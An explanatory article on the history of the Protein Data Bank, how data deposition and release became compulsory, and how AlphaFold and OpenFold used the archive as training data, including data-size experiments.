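# The Protein Data Bank and AlphaFold: how an open archive became training data

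## What the archive holds, who runs it and how it began

The Protein Data Bank (PDB) is the single public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins, DNA, RNA and their complexes that scientists have worked out by experiment. It opened in 1971 with seven structures, and RCSB PDB (2026) counted 260,724 on 1 October 2026. RCSB PDB is the American member of the Worldwide Protein Data Bank (wwPDB), the consortium that runs the archive. Anyone may download and use the contents for any purpose, free of charge. Biologists and drug companies have done so for decades, and Google DeepMind used the archive to train AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of a protein from its sequence.

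### Proteins and how scientists measure their shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that cells join end to end. Cells use twenty standard kinds, and their order along the chain is the protein's sequence. Most chains curl up into a compact shape. Biologists call the overall arrangement of the chain its fold, and many proteins with quite different sequences share the same fold. In 1973 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen argued from his experiments that the sequence determines the shape, which gave people reason to hope that they could calculate a protein's shape from its sequence.

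A protein's shape matters because proteins work by touching other molecules. Myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, has a pocket that holds an iron atom, and oxygen attaches there. Enzymes have clefts that fit the molecules they act on. A drug often works by sitting in such a cleft and blocking it. Any molecule that binds to a protein in this way is called a ligand. A chemist who knows where every atom of the cleft lies can design a drug to fit it. This approach led to ten approved HIV drugs that target the virus's protease, one of its enzymes.

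Atoms are far too small to see with light, and structural biologists get at them indirectly, mostly in three ways.

In X-ray crystallography, a researcher grows a crystal from many copies of a protein and sends X-rays through it. The crystal scatters the beam into a pattern of spots, and the processed measurements of those spots are called structure factors. The detector cannot record all the information needed to locate the electrons, so the researcher has to recover the rest by other means. A computer combines that information with the structure factors to calculate a map of where the electrons lie, and the researcher fits the protein chain into the map.

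Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy works on protein in solution. Inside a strong magnet, radio pulses make the atomic nuclei give off signals that depend on neighbouring atoms, and researchers use these signals to infer which atoms lie close together. A computer then searches for shapes that satisfy all these constraints and usually finds a set of similar ones.

In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), researchers rapidly freeze a thin film of solution containing many thousands of copies of the molecule and image them with an electron beam. Software works out the angle of each view and combines the images into a three-dimensional density map. The researchers then build a model of the atoms to fit the map. The method needs no crystals and works well for very large assemblies.

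Crystallography still accounts for about 80% of the archive, with 207,774 entries against 37,303 from electron microscopy and 14,849 from NMR, but electron microscopy's share is growing quickly. A comparison of the October figures with the RCSB PDB (2026) count of 1 April shows that the archive gained 4,685 X-ray entries and 4,090 electron microscopy entries in six months.

### What an entry contains

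Each of these methods produces a model, which is an interpretation of measurements and may be better or worse. Sending the model and its supporting data to the archive is called deposition. Staff check the submission and give it an identifier, which so far has had four characters (1mbn, for example, is an early model of myoglobin). wwPDB (2026) expects to run out of four-character identifiers by 2028 and will then issue twelve-character ones.

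The core of an entry is its atomic coordinates, three numbers for each atom that give its position in space. The rest covers the chemistry of the chain, any ligands, and some details of how the researchers collected their data and refined the model. In *The Protein Data Bank* (2008), Helen Berman, who helped found the archive and later directed it, counted about 400 separate items of information in a typical entry.

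The archive has many more entries than different proteins. More than 700 entries show the same HIV protease, many with different inhibitors bound to it. Berman cites a 1992 analysis that found about sevenfold repetition among the sequences then on file.

### The founding

Before 1971, a scientist who wanted the coordinates of somebody else's structure had to ask for them and wait for them to arrive by post. Laboratories kept coordinates on punched cards, one per atom, so even myoglobin, a small protein, took more than 1,000 cards. Through the 1960s, people who solved structures and people who wanted to use them met informally to discuss a shared archive. Berman and Gierasch (2021), in *How the Protein Data Bank changed biology*, recall two motives. Colleagues kept asking the crystallographers for data, which were hard to send, and others had begun to suspect that comparing structures would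 produce interesting science. Berman, Vallat and Lawson (2020), in *The data universe of structural biology*, add that researchers already saw how useful the data would be for predicting structures. That could be hindsight, but Berman (2012), in *Memoir*, describes a proposal from that time. As a doctoral student in the 1960s, fascinated by protein folding, she wrote a practice grant proposal to compare the sequences of known structures, which would have required coordinates she had no easy way to get.

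At meetings of the American Crystallographic Association in 1970 and 1971, a group of young crystallographers including Berman, Edgar Meyer and Gerson Cohen pressed for a central repository. The second meeting produced a petition. In June 1971, most of the field's leading figures gathered at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York for a symposium on protein structure. Max Perutz, who had solved the structure of haemoglobin, convened an informal session there on how to collect and distribute data, and the crystallographers present proposed identical files in Britain and the United States. Members of the earlier group took the idea to Walter Hamilton, a chemist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, also in New York, who agreed at once to set up the American file.

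For the British side, Hamilton needed Olga Kennard. She had founded the Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre, whose database had covered the structures of small molecules since 1965, and nobody had more experience of running such a collection. Berman's accounts differ on how the two reached an agreement. In the one she wrote with Gierasch, Hamilton promptly flew to England. *The Protein Data Bank* gives a fuller account, in which Perutz went home and discussed the proposal with Kennard, and Hamilton wrote to her offering to collaborate, then visited later that summer. The outcome is the same in both, but the second account suggests that the archive owed less to Hamilton's impulse alone.

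Meyer, a crystallographer at Texas A&M University, missed the symposium because he had to teach. He had spent his summers at Brookhaven since 1968, writing software to display molecules on a colour television monitor, and in 1971 he finished a program that searched a structure file by the properties of its atoms. *A Crystallographic 4-Simplex* (Meyer, 2014) describes how he showed it to Hamilton that September. From Texas, he connected to the computer at Brookhaven, picked out myoglobin, and extracted every atom within a chosen distance of the iron.

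*Nature New Biology* published the announcement of the Protein Data Bank on 20 October 1971, when the archive is usually said to have held seven structures. Nearly two years later, in August 1973, the International Union of Crystallography's *Notes and News* (1973) described the system as operational, with nine proteins available on magnetic tape. The notice credits Meyer with most of the early work on the file and the entry of the data, with Berman's help.

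### The voluntary years

Hamilton died in 1973, and Tom Koetzle, who had come to Brookhaven as his postdoctoral researcher, took over. Crystallographers did not have to send him their structures. Some did so to safeguard against losing their data, some because they wanted someone else to check it, and some out of public spirit. Many others had published structures and sent nothing. Koetzle wrote to tell them the archive existed, and he and his colleagues wrote to or telephoned crystallographers who had published new papers to ask for coordinates. This was feasible while the field was so small that everyone in it knew nearly everyone else. The archive had only thirteen structures ready for distribution in 1974 and 23 by January 1976.

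Depositors mailed their data on punched cards or tape with a paper form. Staff looked for errors, ran programs to check the geometry, and mailed the depositor a report to approve before they filed the entry. In the mid-1970s they adopted a standard layout, the PDB format, which kept the 80 columns of a punched card and gave each atom a line. People could read it by eye and programmers found it easy to use, so it lasted long after the cards were gone. But it limited the number of atoms in a file, which mattered once researchers began to solve very large structures, and a format called mmCIF eventually replaced it.

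Users also received the data by post. The whole archive fitted on one magnetic tape, and Brookhaven sent out 14 tapes in 1977 and 262 in 1992. Money was so tight that a $33,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation counted as a milestone in 1976. Peter Moore (2021), in *The PDB and the ribosome*, thinks nobody would have been surprised if the American funding agencies had turned down such an odd project.

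This arrangement worked when few structures were coming in. *The Protein Data Bank* (Abola, Manning and colleagues, 1996), written by members of the Brookhaven team and its partners, describes a manual system built for a staff of one or two, in which one person handled each entry from arrival to release. The archive gained 15 to 25 structures a year before 1987, but by the mid-1990s about 25 arrived every week. A backlog of about 800 entries had built up by mid-1993, and Brookhaven cleared it by January 1994 with more staff and more automation.

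### From Brookhaven to a consortium

Joel Sussman succeeded Koetzle in 1994. Four years later the National Science Foundation called for proposals to run the archive, and Berman, by then at Rutgers University, bid with Philip Bourne of the San Diego Supercomputer Center and Gary Gilliland of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their group, the Research Collaboratory for Structural Bioinformatics (RCSB), won. The award was $10 million over five years from the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and two branches of the National Institutes of Health, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Protein Data Bank Quarterly Newsletter* (1999). The RCSB took over management in 1999.

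The same newsletter reprinted a letter from Morten Kjeldgaard of Aarhus University in Denmark, who wrote that the decision had surprised many crystallographers, especially outside the United States, and that many saw in it the arrogance of a country that was paying the bills. He also worried that database specialists were taking over an archive that crystallographers had filled, since the winning proposal had much about new databases and little about deposition. But he conceded that Brookhaven had been reluctant to modernise its format and had left many bookkeeping errors in the files uncorrected.

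In 2003, the RCSB and its counterparts in Europe and Japan founded the wwPDB and agreed to maintain one archive under common rules, which at least partly answered the complaint about American control. *Announcing the launch of Protein Data Bank China as an Associate Member* (Xu, Velankar and colleagues, 2023) describes how the partnership has grown since. The members now divide most incoming structures by the region they come from.

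| Member | Joined | Main responsibility | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCSB PDB (United States) | 2003 | Structures from the Americas; safekeeping of the PDB archive | National Science Foundation, National Institutes of Health, Department of Energy |
| PDB in Europe | 2003 | Structures from most of Europe and from Africa | European Molecular Biology Laboratory, Wellcome Trust, two UK research councils, European Union |
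| PDB Japan | 2003 | Structures from Asia outside China, Oceania, Russia and Belarus | Two Japanese government research agencies |
| Biological Magnetic Resonance Data Bank (United States) | 2006 | NMR measurements | US National Institute of General Medical Sciences |
| Electron Microscopy Data Bank (United Kingdom) | 2021 | Cryo-EM density maps | European Molecular Biology Laboratory, Wellcome Trust |
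| PDB China (associate member) | 2022 | Structures from China | Chinese Academy of Sciences (through its Shanghai Advanced Research Institute), ShanghaiTech University |

No central budget pays for the archive. *The Protein Data Bank archive as an open data resource* (Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues, 2014) describes this as both a weakness and a strength. Each centre could fail the funding review it faces every three to five years, but they are unlikely to all fail at once.

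### Growth and cost

The archive held 957 structures in 1992, 10,000 by 1999 and 100,000 by 2014. It gained an average of about 45 structures a year in its first two decades, 6,000 a year between 1999 and 2014, and some 13,000 a year from then until October 2026. Better laboratory methods account for much of the acceleration. Gene cloning let researchers produce almost any protein in quantity, and particle accelerators called synchrotrons gave them X-ray beams strong enough to study tiny crystals. Even the people closest to the archive found its growth hard to forecast. In 1996 Abola and colleagues expected more than 30,000 entries by 2000, about three times what it held in 1999.

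The archive's American centre processed 6,698 new structures in 2023, about 40% of the world's total. By its own estimates, this cost roughly $2.8 million, or about $420 per structure. Preserving all 214,070 structures then in the archive cost another $2.2 million, or about $10 per structure for the year, and distribution through the centre's website cost $2.5 million more. The centre estimates that replacing the whole collection would cost $21 billion, or roughly $98,000 per structure.

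If those figures are even roughly right, processing a new structure costs less than 0.5 per cent of what it costs to determine one. Laboratories and their funders had already paid to determine the structures, for their own reasons, so the archive needed only a small additional sum to collect the results. A science that does not already produce measurements in bulk would also have to pay to produce them.

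The $21 billion replacement value deserves more caution than the other numbers, because it rests on an assumed average price for an experiment and comes from an organisation that has to justify its grants. The processing and preservation costs are budgets divided by the number of structures, though they leave out what the centres in Europe and Asia spend. The price of an experiment also varies widely. Once a laboratory knows how to crystallise a protein, solving its structure again with a different ligand bound is usually far cheaper than the first attempt, and the archive holds many such repeats.

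## How depositing and releasing structures became compulsory

While deposition was voluntary, a crystallographer could publish a structure with a few pictures and withhold the coordinates, which made it hard for readers to check the claims or build on them. During the 1980s, a number of crystallographers campaigned to end this practice. Richard Dickerson wrote to colleagues and journals urging authors to deposit their coordinates. Fred Richards circulated a petition to make deposition a condition of publication, and almost 200 colleagues signed it. Berman and colleagues, who recount this history in *The data universe of structural biology*, add that several committees studied the matter. The decisive one belonged to the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr), the field's world body, and took several years to settle what authors should deposit and when.

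### The 1989 guidelines

The committee's work led to the IUCr's *Policy on Publication and the Deposition of Data from Crystallographic Studies* (1989). Anyone who published a protein structure was supposed to deposit the coordinates and structure factors at Brookhaven and say so in the paper. Authors who had only traced the chain's path could deposit coordinates for one atom per amino acid, while those who discussed atomic details were supposed to deposit the full list of coordinates.

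Authors could also ask for a hold, a period during which the archive kept their data from the public. A hold could last up to a year after publication for coordinates and up to four years for structure factors. The IUCr reasoned that early results are often wrong in detail and that the people who did the work should have a chance to finish it. But it did not want to protect authors indefinitely, because data that never leave a laboratory may be lost for good.

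Whether authors had to deposit structure factors is less clear than later accounts suggest. Under the 1989 text, authors "should" deposit both kinds of data. Yet Baker, Blundell and colleagues (1996), in *Deposition of macromolecular data*, described structure factors as recommended but not insisted on. They were in a position to know, since they included the head of the archive and the current and previous chairmen of the responsible IUCr commission. In practice depositors treated structure factors as optional, and around 1994 only a quarter of X-ray depositions included them.

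The IUCr could bind only its own journals, so wider adoption depended on other publishers and on funders. Baker and Saenger (1999), in *Deposition and release of macromolecular structural data*, reported that few journals had required deposition before the guidelines, but that almost all now required at least the coordinates. The US National Institutes of Health based its policy for grant holders on the same guidelines.

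Journals did not always enforce their rules on depositing coordinates. Alexander Wlodawer, a crystallographer at the US National Cancer Institute, reported in a letter to the IUCr's newsletter, *Making protein structure coordinates available*, that *Cell*, *Nature*, *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry* had published papers without them. He wrote to the editors of all four. Those at *Nature Structural Biology* and *Biochemistry* replied, and the missing coordinates followed, but those at *Cell* and *Nature* did not answer. Kurt Giles of the Weizmann Institute in Israel also complained to *Nature*, about a 1996 paper, and the coordinates reached the archive ten days later. Describing this in the April 1997 newsletter of Brookhaven National Laboratory, Giles suspected that editors overlooked missing identifiers because journals usually printed them in a footnote near the end of the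 references. If he was right, much of the problem was carelessness that a check at the journal's office could fix. Wlodawer wanted a harsher remedy, in which journals would turn away authors who had previously published there without depositing.

### The dispute over holds

Under the rules, authors could still withhold a structure for a year, and more and more of them did. In July 1992 the archive had 47 entries on hold. A few years later Wlodawer counted 19 held entries for lysozyme alone, an enzyme crystallographers had studied since the 1960s, and asked what could possibly justify the delay.

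Researchers justified keeping coordinates private mostly on grounds of fairness. Solving a structure could take years, and a laboratory that had done that work wanted to carry out the follow-up studies before rivals could do them without any experimental effort. Industrial funding was another reason. Brookhaven National Laboratory told its readers in April 1998 that some industrial sponsors let researchers publish their results only if the coordinates stayed private for another year.

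In October 1997 Joel Sussman, then head of the archive, proposed ending all holds at publication. Three months later he, Wlodawer and four others published a letter in *Science*, with an introduction by the journal's editor, Floyd Bloom (Bloom, Wlodawer and colleagues, 1998, *Immediate Release of Crystallographic Data*). Their main point was that structures could be solved much faster than when the IUCr wrote its rules. In the 1980s a structure rarely took less than a year to solve, but better ways of producing and crystallising proteins, better X-ray equipment and better software had since cut the time so far that it was often shorter than the hold. They also argued that a structure is of little use to anyone else without its coordinates, whether for comparing proteins or designing drugs, and that no single group could exhaust the data's uses. The new uses they listed included drawing statistics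 from many known structures to help predict how other proteins fold. They added that scientists who sequenced genes had never allowed long holds.

Baker and Saenger answered the argument from speed by pointing out that crystallographers had moved on to harder proteins, many of which still took years to solve. They also worried that if companies could no longer delay release, some might stop publishing or choose journals that did not require deposition. The archive would then never receive structures that it would otherwise have received late. Nobody knew at the time how companies would react.

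*Nature Structural Biology* held an online vote on whether coordinates should be released on publication, and *Science* urged its readers to take part. According to the IUCr's *Turn 'em loose*, 855 of the 1,261 voters were in favour. Support was 86% among government scientists, 74% among academics and 53% in industry. Baker and Saenger, the IUCr's president and the chair of its commission on biological molecules, still thought crystallographers were evenly split. The vote and their assessment could both be right, because biologists and modellers who used structures but never solved any could also vote.

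Journals acted before the IUCr. In the spring of 1998, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* told authors that it would no longer accept the one-year hold. By July, Brookhaven National Laboratory listed *Nature*, *Science*, *Proteins* and *Nucleic Acids Research* as having the same policy. On 9 July the archive introduced new deposition software that included "release on publication" as an option, which authors previously had to request specially. The software also let an entry go public as soon as its author approved it, and staff would make corrections afterward. Before then, even authors who wanted no hold had to wait, because the archive took an average of 119 days to release an entry in 1997.

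In December 1998, Sussman reported in *Protein Data Bank Deposits* that depositors were asking to delay the release of under 22% of new entries, down from more than 75% a year earlier.

The 75% is hard to reconcile with the January letter from Sussman and his co-signatories, which put the share of entries not released immediately at "nearly half". Wlodawer's *Open letter*, a petition to the IUCr from the same weeks, gives a similar figure, with as many as 45% of new structures unavailable when their papers came out. Part of the gap arises because Sussman's percentages cover what depositors requested, while Wlodawer's covers what readers could obtain. The January letter also mentions a recent drop in holds. Some authors who only wanted to wait for their paper to be published may have requested a year's hold because the old software had no closer option.

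The 22% covers only the 813 entries, out of 931, that came in through the new software. But even if depositors had requested holds for all the other 118, the share would have been about 32%, so holds did become much less common. The change lasted. RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition and Processing* reports that of the 4,894 structures deposited in the first nine months of 2005, 14% were on hold, 69% were waiting for publication, and 17% were released at once.

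As a compromise, the IUCr's *Guidelines for the deposition and release of macromolecular coordinate and experimental data* (2000) said that authors should normally release all their data on publication but could request a delay of up to six months. Journals were to withhold final acceptance until they had the entry's identifier, and to check that the archive had received the data.

### Handing over the evidence

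Coordinates record the conclusions that researchers drew from their data. If the structure factors are available too, others can recalculate the electron density map and check how well the model fits it. Baker and colleagues made this point in 1996, and also noted that participants at a meeting in Calcutta kept reporting that they had lost their data. Archive staff saw the same problem. Brookhaven National Laboratory reported in January 1999 that one of the most popular uses of the stored structure factors was to replace data that crystallographers had mislaid.

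By then more than half of X-ray depositions included structure factors. The IUCr began requiring them for its own journals in 2000, and the wwPDB extended the requirement to every X-ray deposition in 2008. The wwPDB also began requiring NMR chemical shifts (signals that reflect each nucleus's surroundings) in 2010 and electron microscopy maps in 2016.

The archive had checked incoming models long before this. Under the procedure Brookhaven National Laboratory set out in January 1998, the software would reject a file that listed the same atom twice, or in which more than 10% of the atoms were unusually close to neighbouring molecules in the crystal. An entry would carry a warning if more than 20% of its amino acids had backbone angles outside the normal range. These checks detect badly built models, but a well-built model can pass them without matching the experiment.

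The 2008 rule made that second kind of check possible for every new crystal structure, and suspicions that the archive contained some fraudulent structures made it more urgent. The wwPDB asked specialists led by Randy Read to recommend what to test. They ran candidate checks on the whole archive, then about 70,000 entries, and published their recommendations in 2011. The wwPDB now produces a validation report for every structure it receives. The report shows how well the model fits the measurements, whether atoms overlap and whether the chain bends implausibly, and it ranks the structure against the whole archive and against others of similar resolution (the fineness of detail in the data).

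A validation report is most useful if referees see it before a paper is published. Berman, Kleywegt and colleagues (2013), in *Comment on Timely deposition of macromolecular structures is necessary for peer review*, note that *Acta Crystallographica Section D* began requiring a report with each manuscript in 2010, and the *Journal of Biological Chemistry* in 2012. Berman and colleagues also agreed to let depositors hide an entry's title until release, presumably because competitors could learn from the title alone what was about to be published.

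### A format for machines

In the punched-card layout of the old PDB format, a number's meaning depended on its position on the line. In mmCIF, every item has a name, and a dictionary defines the item's meaning, allowed values and relationships to other items. A program can therefore read an entry without guessing and detect missing or contradictory data.

An IUCr working group under Paula Fitzgerald of the drug company Merck began to develop the mmCIF format in 1990. The group originally aimed to record an experiment in enough detail for a computer to write the paper's methods section. Users resisted strongly, partly because hundreds of programs depended on the old format. In July 1998 Brookhaven expected mmCIF to become its main format soon, but the developers of the leading crystallography programs did not agree to adopt it until 2011. The archive could then recombine very large structures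 that it had been forced to split across several files. Since 2019 the wwPDB has accepted X-ray structures only in mmCIF.

### Choosing proteins to fill the gaps

None of these rules influenced which proteins researchers studied, and they often returned to the same ones. HIV protease, for example, has hundreds of entries. The US Protein Structure Initiative, which the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS) launched in 2000, instead aimed to find a structure for every distinct protein shape. Its centres looked for targets unlike anything already in the archive, because a new fold could serve as a template for modelling many related proteins.

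The programme also separated release from publication. NIGMS's *Policy on Release of Structures* required centres to deposit coordinates and structure factors for immediate release within four weeks of completing a structure, whether or not they had written a paper, and did not let them request a hold. The rule's weakness was that the deadline depended on when a structure counted as complete. When public agencies from nine countries agreed on timely release in April 2000, Butler (2000) observed in *but data release remains an open question* that researchers would still decide for themselves when a structure was finished, because there was no agreed definition.

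### What the rules gave to machine learning

The deposit rule that journals adopted after 1989 probably mattered most for training models on the archive, because it made the collection a nearly complete record of published structures. A voluntary archive would have held only what authors chose to send. The Protein Structure Initiative made the collection more varied.

Prompt release was hotly disputed in 1998, but it made relatively little difference to the amount of data available. The archive held just over 160,000 structures in early 2020 and was gaining some 13,000 a year, so a one-year hold on every new entry would have withheld only about 8%. The indirect effect may have been larger. Crystallographers now solve more than 90% of new crystal structures by starting from a known or predicted structure of a similar protein, and long holds would have slowed that work.

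Thanks to mmCIF, a developer can process the whole archive with one program and use the validation data to leave out doubtful models. The wwPDB releases the files under CC0, a legal notice that gives up copyright as far as the law allows, so a company can train a commercial product on them without asking permission.

In most cases, researchers still have to deposit a structure only when they publish it in a journal. They often post preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed, without the coordinates. An appeal on the website of the crystallography program Phenix, signed "James", asked structural biologists to pledge to release both together. The rule does not apply to drug companies when they solve a structure and never publish it. A few have deposited such structures anyway, including some of HIV protease in the 1990s, but the rest stay private.

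## How AlphaFold used the archive, and how much the data mattered

The more complete the archive became, the harder it was to test prediction programs fairly. A program can look impressive on a protein whose structure is already public, either because its developers tuned it on that protein or because it copied the structure of a closely related one. CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest held every two years since 1994, avoids this problem by using structures that laboratories have solved, or are about to solve, but have not released. Teams receive only the sequences and submit predicted structures, which independent assessors compare with the experimental ones. The contest depends on laboratories keeping new structures private for a few months. The archive's release rules allow this because they take effect only on publication.

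If a target has a relative in the archive, a team can start from the relative's structure and adjust it. Targets without one are much harder to predict. Predictions improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*, and teams still could not predict the hardest targets accurately.

DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, entered the first version of AlphaFold in a 2018 assessment against 97 other groups. The assessors divided the 84 target proteins into 104 domains, sections of chain that fold more or less independently. For 43 of these, the archive held no relative or only a doubtful one. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020) report in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* that AlphaFold predicted 24 of the 43 with high accuracy, which they defined as a score of at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely the overall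 shape matched the experimental structure. The next best method predicted 14 with high accuracy.

For the 2020 contest, DeepMind replaced the program with a completely different one, AlphaFold 2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (Å), against 2.8 Å for the next best team. Both figures leave out the worst-fitting 5% of each protein. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. In CASP's ranking, reproduced in *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up, David Baker's team, scored 92.1.

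### What AlphaFold 2 trained on

A neural network starts with arbitrary internal settings. During training, software gives it an input, compares its output with a known answer, and adjusts the settings to reduce the error, repeating this millions of times. For AlphaFold 2, the known answers were structures of protein chains from the PDB, and the error mainly measured how far the predicted atoms lay from their experimental positions.

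DeepMind trained AlphaFold only on structures released by 30 April 2018, two years before the CASP contest, so it could also test the program on structures the archive released later. For 3,144 newer chains with no close relative in the training data, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å, somewhat larger than AlphaFold's error at CASP but still far smaller than earlier programs' errors in the contest.

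The archive's many repeats could have skewed the training, so DeepMind grouped chains that shared at least 40% of their sequence, and the software picked chains from larger groups less often. Together, the hundreds of HIV protease entries counted for about as much as one entry for a protein that nobody else had studied. In the first stage of training, the software cut each chain to a stretch of 256 amino acids, and the network trained on about 10 million such samples. A shorter second stage used stretches of 384. The two stages took about eleven days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips.

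The network's main input was a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), a table in which each row is the sequence of a related protein and each column is a position in the chain. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may make the protein unstable unless the other changes too, so the two positions tend to vary together over evolutionary time. Columns that vary together are therefore evidence that those positions are close in space. This evidence can be misleading, since two positions may also vary together because both touch a third.

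These sequences come from DNA sequencing, which is far cheaper than structure determination. DeepMind searched several public databases and built one of its own, BFD, with 2.2 billion protein sequences. At the time, laboratories had determined structures for only about 100,000 different proteins.

Jumper and colleagues measured how much the sequences contributed. Accuracy fell steeply when an alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, while more than 100 sequences brought little further gain. When they repeated the CASP predictions without BFD and MGnify, a public database of sequences from environmental samples, the average score fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Scores for most proteins hardly changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

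AlphaFold 2 could also take the coordinates of a few related structures as templates. These were optional, and DeepMind trained some of its five final models without them. For the contest, the program searched for templates in a copy of the archive from May 2020, so they could be newer than its training data.

Finally, DeepMind used a network trained on the PDB to produce more training data, a technique called self-distillation. The network predicted structures for 355,993 sequences. DeepMind kept the confident predictions and trained a new network from scratch, drawing 75% of the examples from the predicted set and 25% from the PDB. The new network could still learn from these predictions because it had to reach the same structures from less information. The software gave it only fragments of the proteins and parts of their alignments. Jumper and colleagues found that this step improved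 accuracy considerably, although training on the PDB alone already gave high accuracy.

AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and ligands. To learn this, it needed the coordinates of those other molecules, which PDB entries had always included but AlphaFold 2 did not predict. It also uses a general-purpose network in place of AlphaFold 2's module with built-in rules of geometry. *SeedFold* (2025), a paper from the technology company ByteDance, argues that such a network needs more training data because it has to learn the geometry from examples.

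### Training on a fraction of the archive

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 but not the code or alignments used to train it. A team led by Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University rebuilt both and used them to train OpenFold, a copy that matches AlphaFold 2's accuracy. The alignments alone took more than four million hours of computing, according to *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023).

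In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) tested whether AlphaFold's approach could work for molecules with much less data. The PDB had only 1,664 RNA structures, for example, against about 132,000 different protein chains in OpenFold's training set. The program reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of the training time, so they could retrain it repeatedly in short runs. For some runs they picked between 1,000 and 17,000 chains at random. For others they removed whole categories of structure, using CATH, a catalogue that sorts protein domains into 1,385 fold types. They also trained one version almost entirely on proteins made of helices, where the chain coils, and another on proteins made of sheets, where stretches of chain lie side by side.

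The OpenFold team scored the results by lDDT on nearly 200 other proteins. To calculate lDDT, a program takes the pairs of atoms within 15 Å of each other in the experimental structure and finds the share whose distance the prediction reproduces to within 0.5 Å. It repeats this for tolerances of 1, 2 and 4 Å and averages the four shares. The OpenFold scores use one atom per amino acid.

| Training set | Protein chains | lDDT |
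|---|---|---|
| Full set | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random 7.6% | 10,000 | above 0.81 |
| Random 0.76% | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| A tenth of the fold types | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| A twentieth of the fold types | 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Mostly helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Mostly sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |

Variety mattered much more than size. The 6,400 chains from a tenth of the fold types gave worse results than 5,000 chosen at random, and 2,000 chains from a twentieth of the fold types gave worse results than a random 1,000. Still, even the narrowest training sets worked better than one might expect. Ahdritz and colleagues think the program mostly learns local patterns, such as which features of an alignment go with a helix, and depends less on having examples of every overall fold. Even a thousand chains of average length provide many examples of local patterns, because they contain about a quarter of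 a million amino acids.

The 1,000-chain version beat the first AlphaFold, whose median lDDT in the 2018 contest was 0.62, and Ahdritz and colleagues conclude that AlphaFold 2's design is 100 times more data-efficient. That probably overstates the gain. The two scores come from different proteins, and Senior and colleagues found the contest's targets harder than their own test set. Ahdritz and colleagues also put the first AlphaFold's training set at more than 100,000 chains, whereas Senior and colleagues report 29,427 domains, chosen to avoid near-duplicates. By that count, the new design needed about a thirtieth as many examples.

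The short runs are a more serious limitation. Ahdritz and colleagues warn that a briefly trained program does not learn the rarer local shapes or finer physical detail that a fully trained one does. On the other hand, the small training sets were at a disadvantage because the team left out self-distillation, which would have leaked information from the full archive. Fully trained, OpenFold scores about 0.90. Nobody has tested how much of the rise from 0.83 to 0.90 depends on the other 120,000 or so chains. It may depend on them heavily, because a small sample contains few examples of rare features.

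### How much credit the archive deserves

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, who received his part for designing new proteins. All three credited the PDB. A year earlier, when AlphaFold won the Lasker Award, *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) described AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental structures and decades of work on statistical methods.

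It is hard to see what could have taken the archive's place. Physical simulation was too slow and too inaccurate, even for proteins of moderate size. Early methods extracted some structural information from sequence alignments without using any experimental structures, but they fell well short of atomic accuracy. Self-distillation needs a network that has already been trained. The OpenFold results also suggest that an archive limited to a few popular kinds of protein would have been much less useful, which supports the case for programmes such as the Protein Structure Initiative that looked for new folds.

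But the archive was not enough by itself. Every team at CASP could download it, and most finished far behind DeepMind. DeepMind's own two programs also had nearly the same archive. The first AlphaFold used a copy from 15 March 2018, and AlphaFold 2 trained on structures released by 30 April 2018. Six weeks of new structures cannot explain the difference in their performance. AlphaFold 2 did have more sequences to work with, and it made fuller use of the archive by training on whole chains and consulting templates. But removing the BFD and MGnify sequence databases lowered its score by only 6.1 points on average, and Ahdritz and colleagues found that templates added little. Most of the improvement must have come from the design of the network and the way DeepMind trained it.

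A reviewer of the AlphaFold 2 paper, couteiral, gives more of the credit to evolution. The August 2026 essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* argues that the breakthrough lay in how well the program extracted the evolutionary signal from alignments. It estimates the cost of the computing at about $80,000 in 2026 prices, which would make computing costs an unlikely reason for the rivals' failure. But that estimate covers only one training run and excludes failed designs and the computing for the alignments. Ahdritz and colleagues agree that the alignments were essential, but caution that nobody has shown that AlphaFold 2's design works on problems without such an evolutionary signal.

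Small training sets may work only because DeepMind had already found the right design by testing ideas on the full archive. This is plausible but can't be tested, because no one can rerun the invention of AlphaFold 2 with 10,000 chains. Developers choose between designs by comparing results, and small differences are easier to detect with plenty of varied data to train and test on. A random sample of 10,000 chains also reflects the variety of the full archive, so it differs from what was available when the archive reached 10,000 entries in 1999. Many of those entries were repeats, and the sequence databases of the time were much smaller than later ones.

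Even if 10,000 structures were enough, replacing that many would cost about $1 billion, based on the archive's estimate of roughly $98,000 each.

### Where more structures still help

If alignments are the reason AlphaFold 2 needed so few structures, data should matter more for molecules whose alignments reveal little. Antibodies are a good test because the immune system assembles and mutates them at random within a single body, so the loops that bind a target have no long shared history to learn from. *Conformation-Aware Structure Prediction of Antigen-Recognizing Immune Proteins* (2025) describes an experiment much like OpenFold's, in which a prediction program was trained on varying fractions of the known structures of antibodies and T-cell receptors, another kind of immune protein. For the loops least like any known example, accuracy rose linearly as the training set grew, with no sign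 of levelling off.

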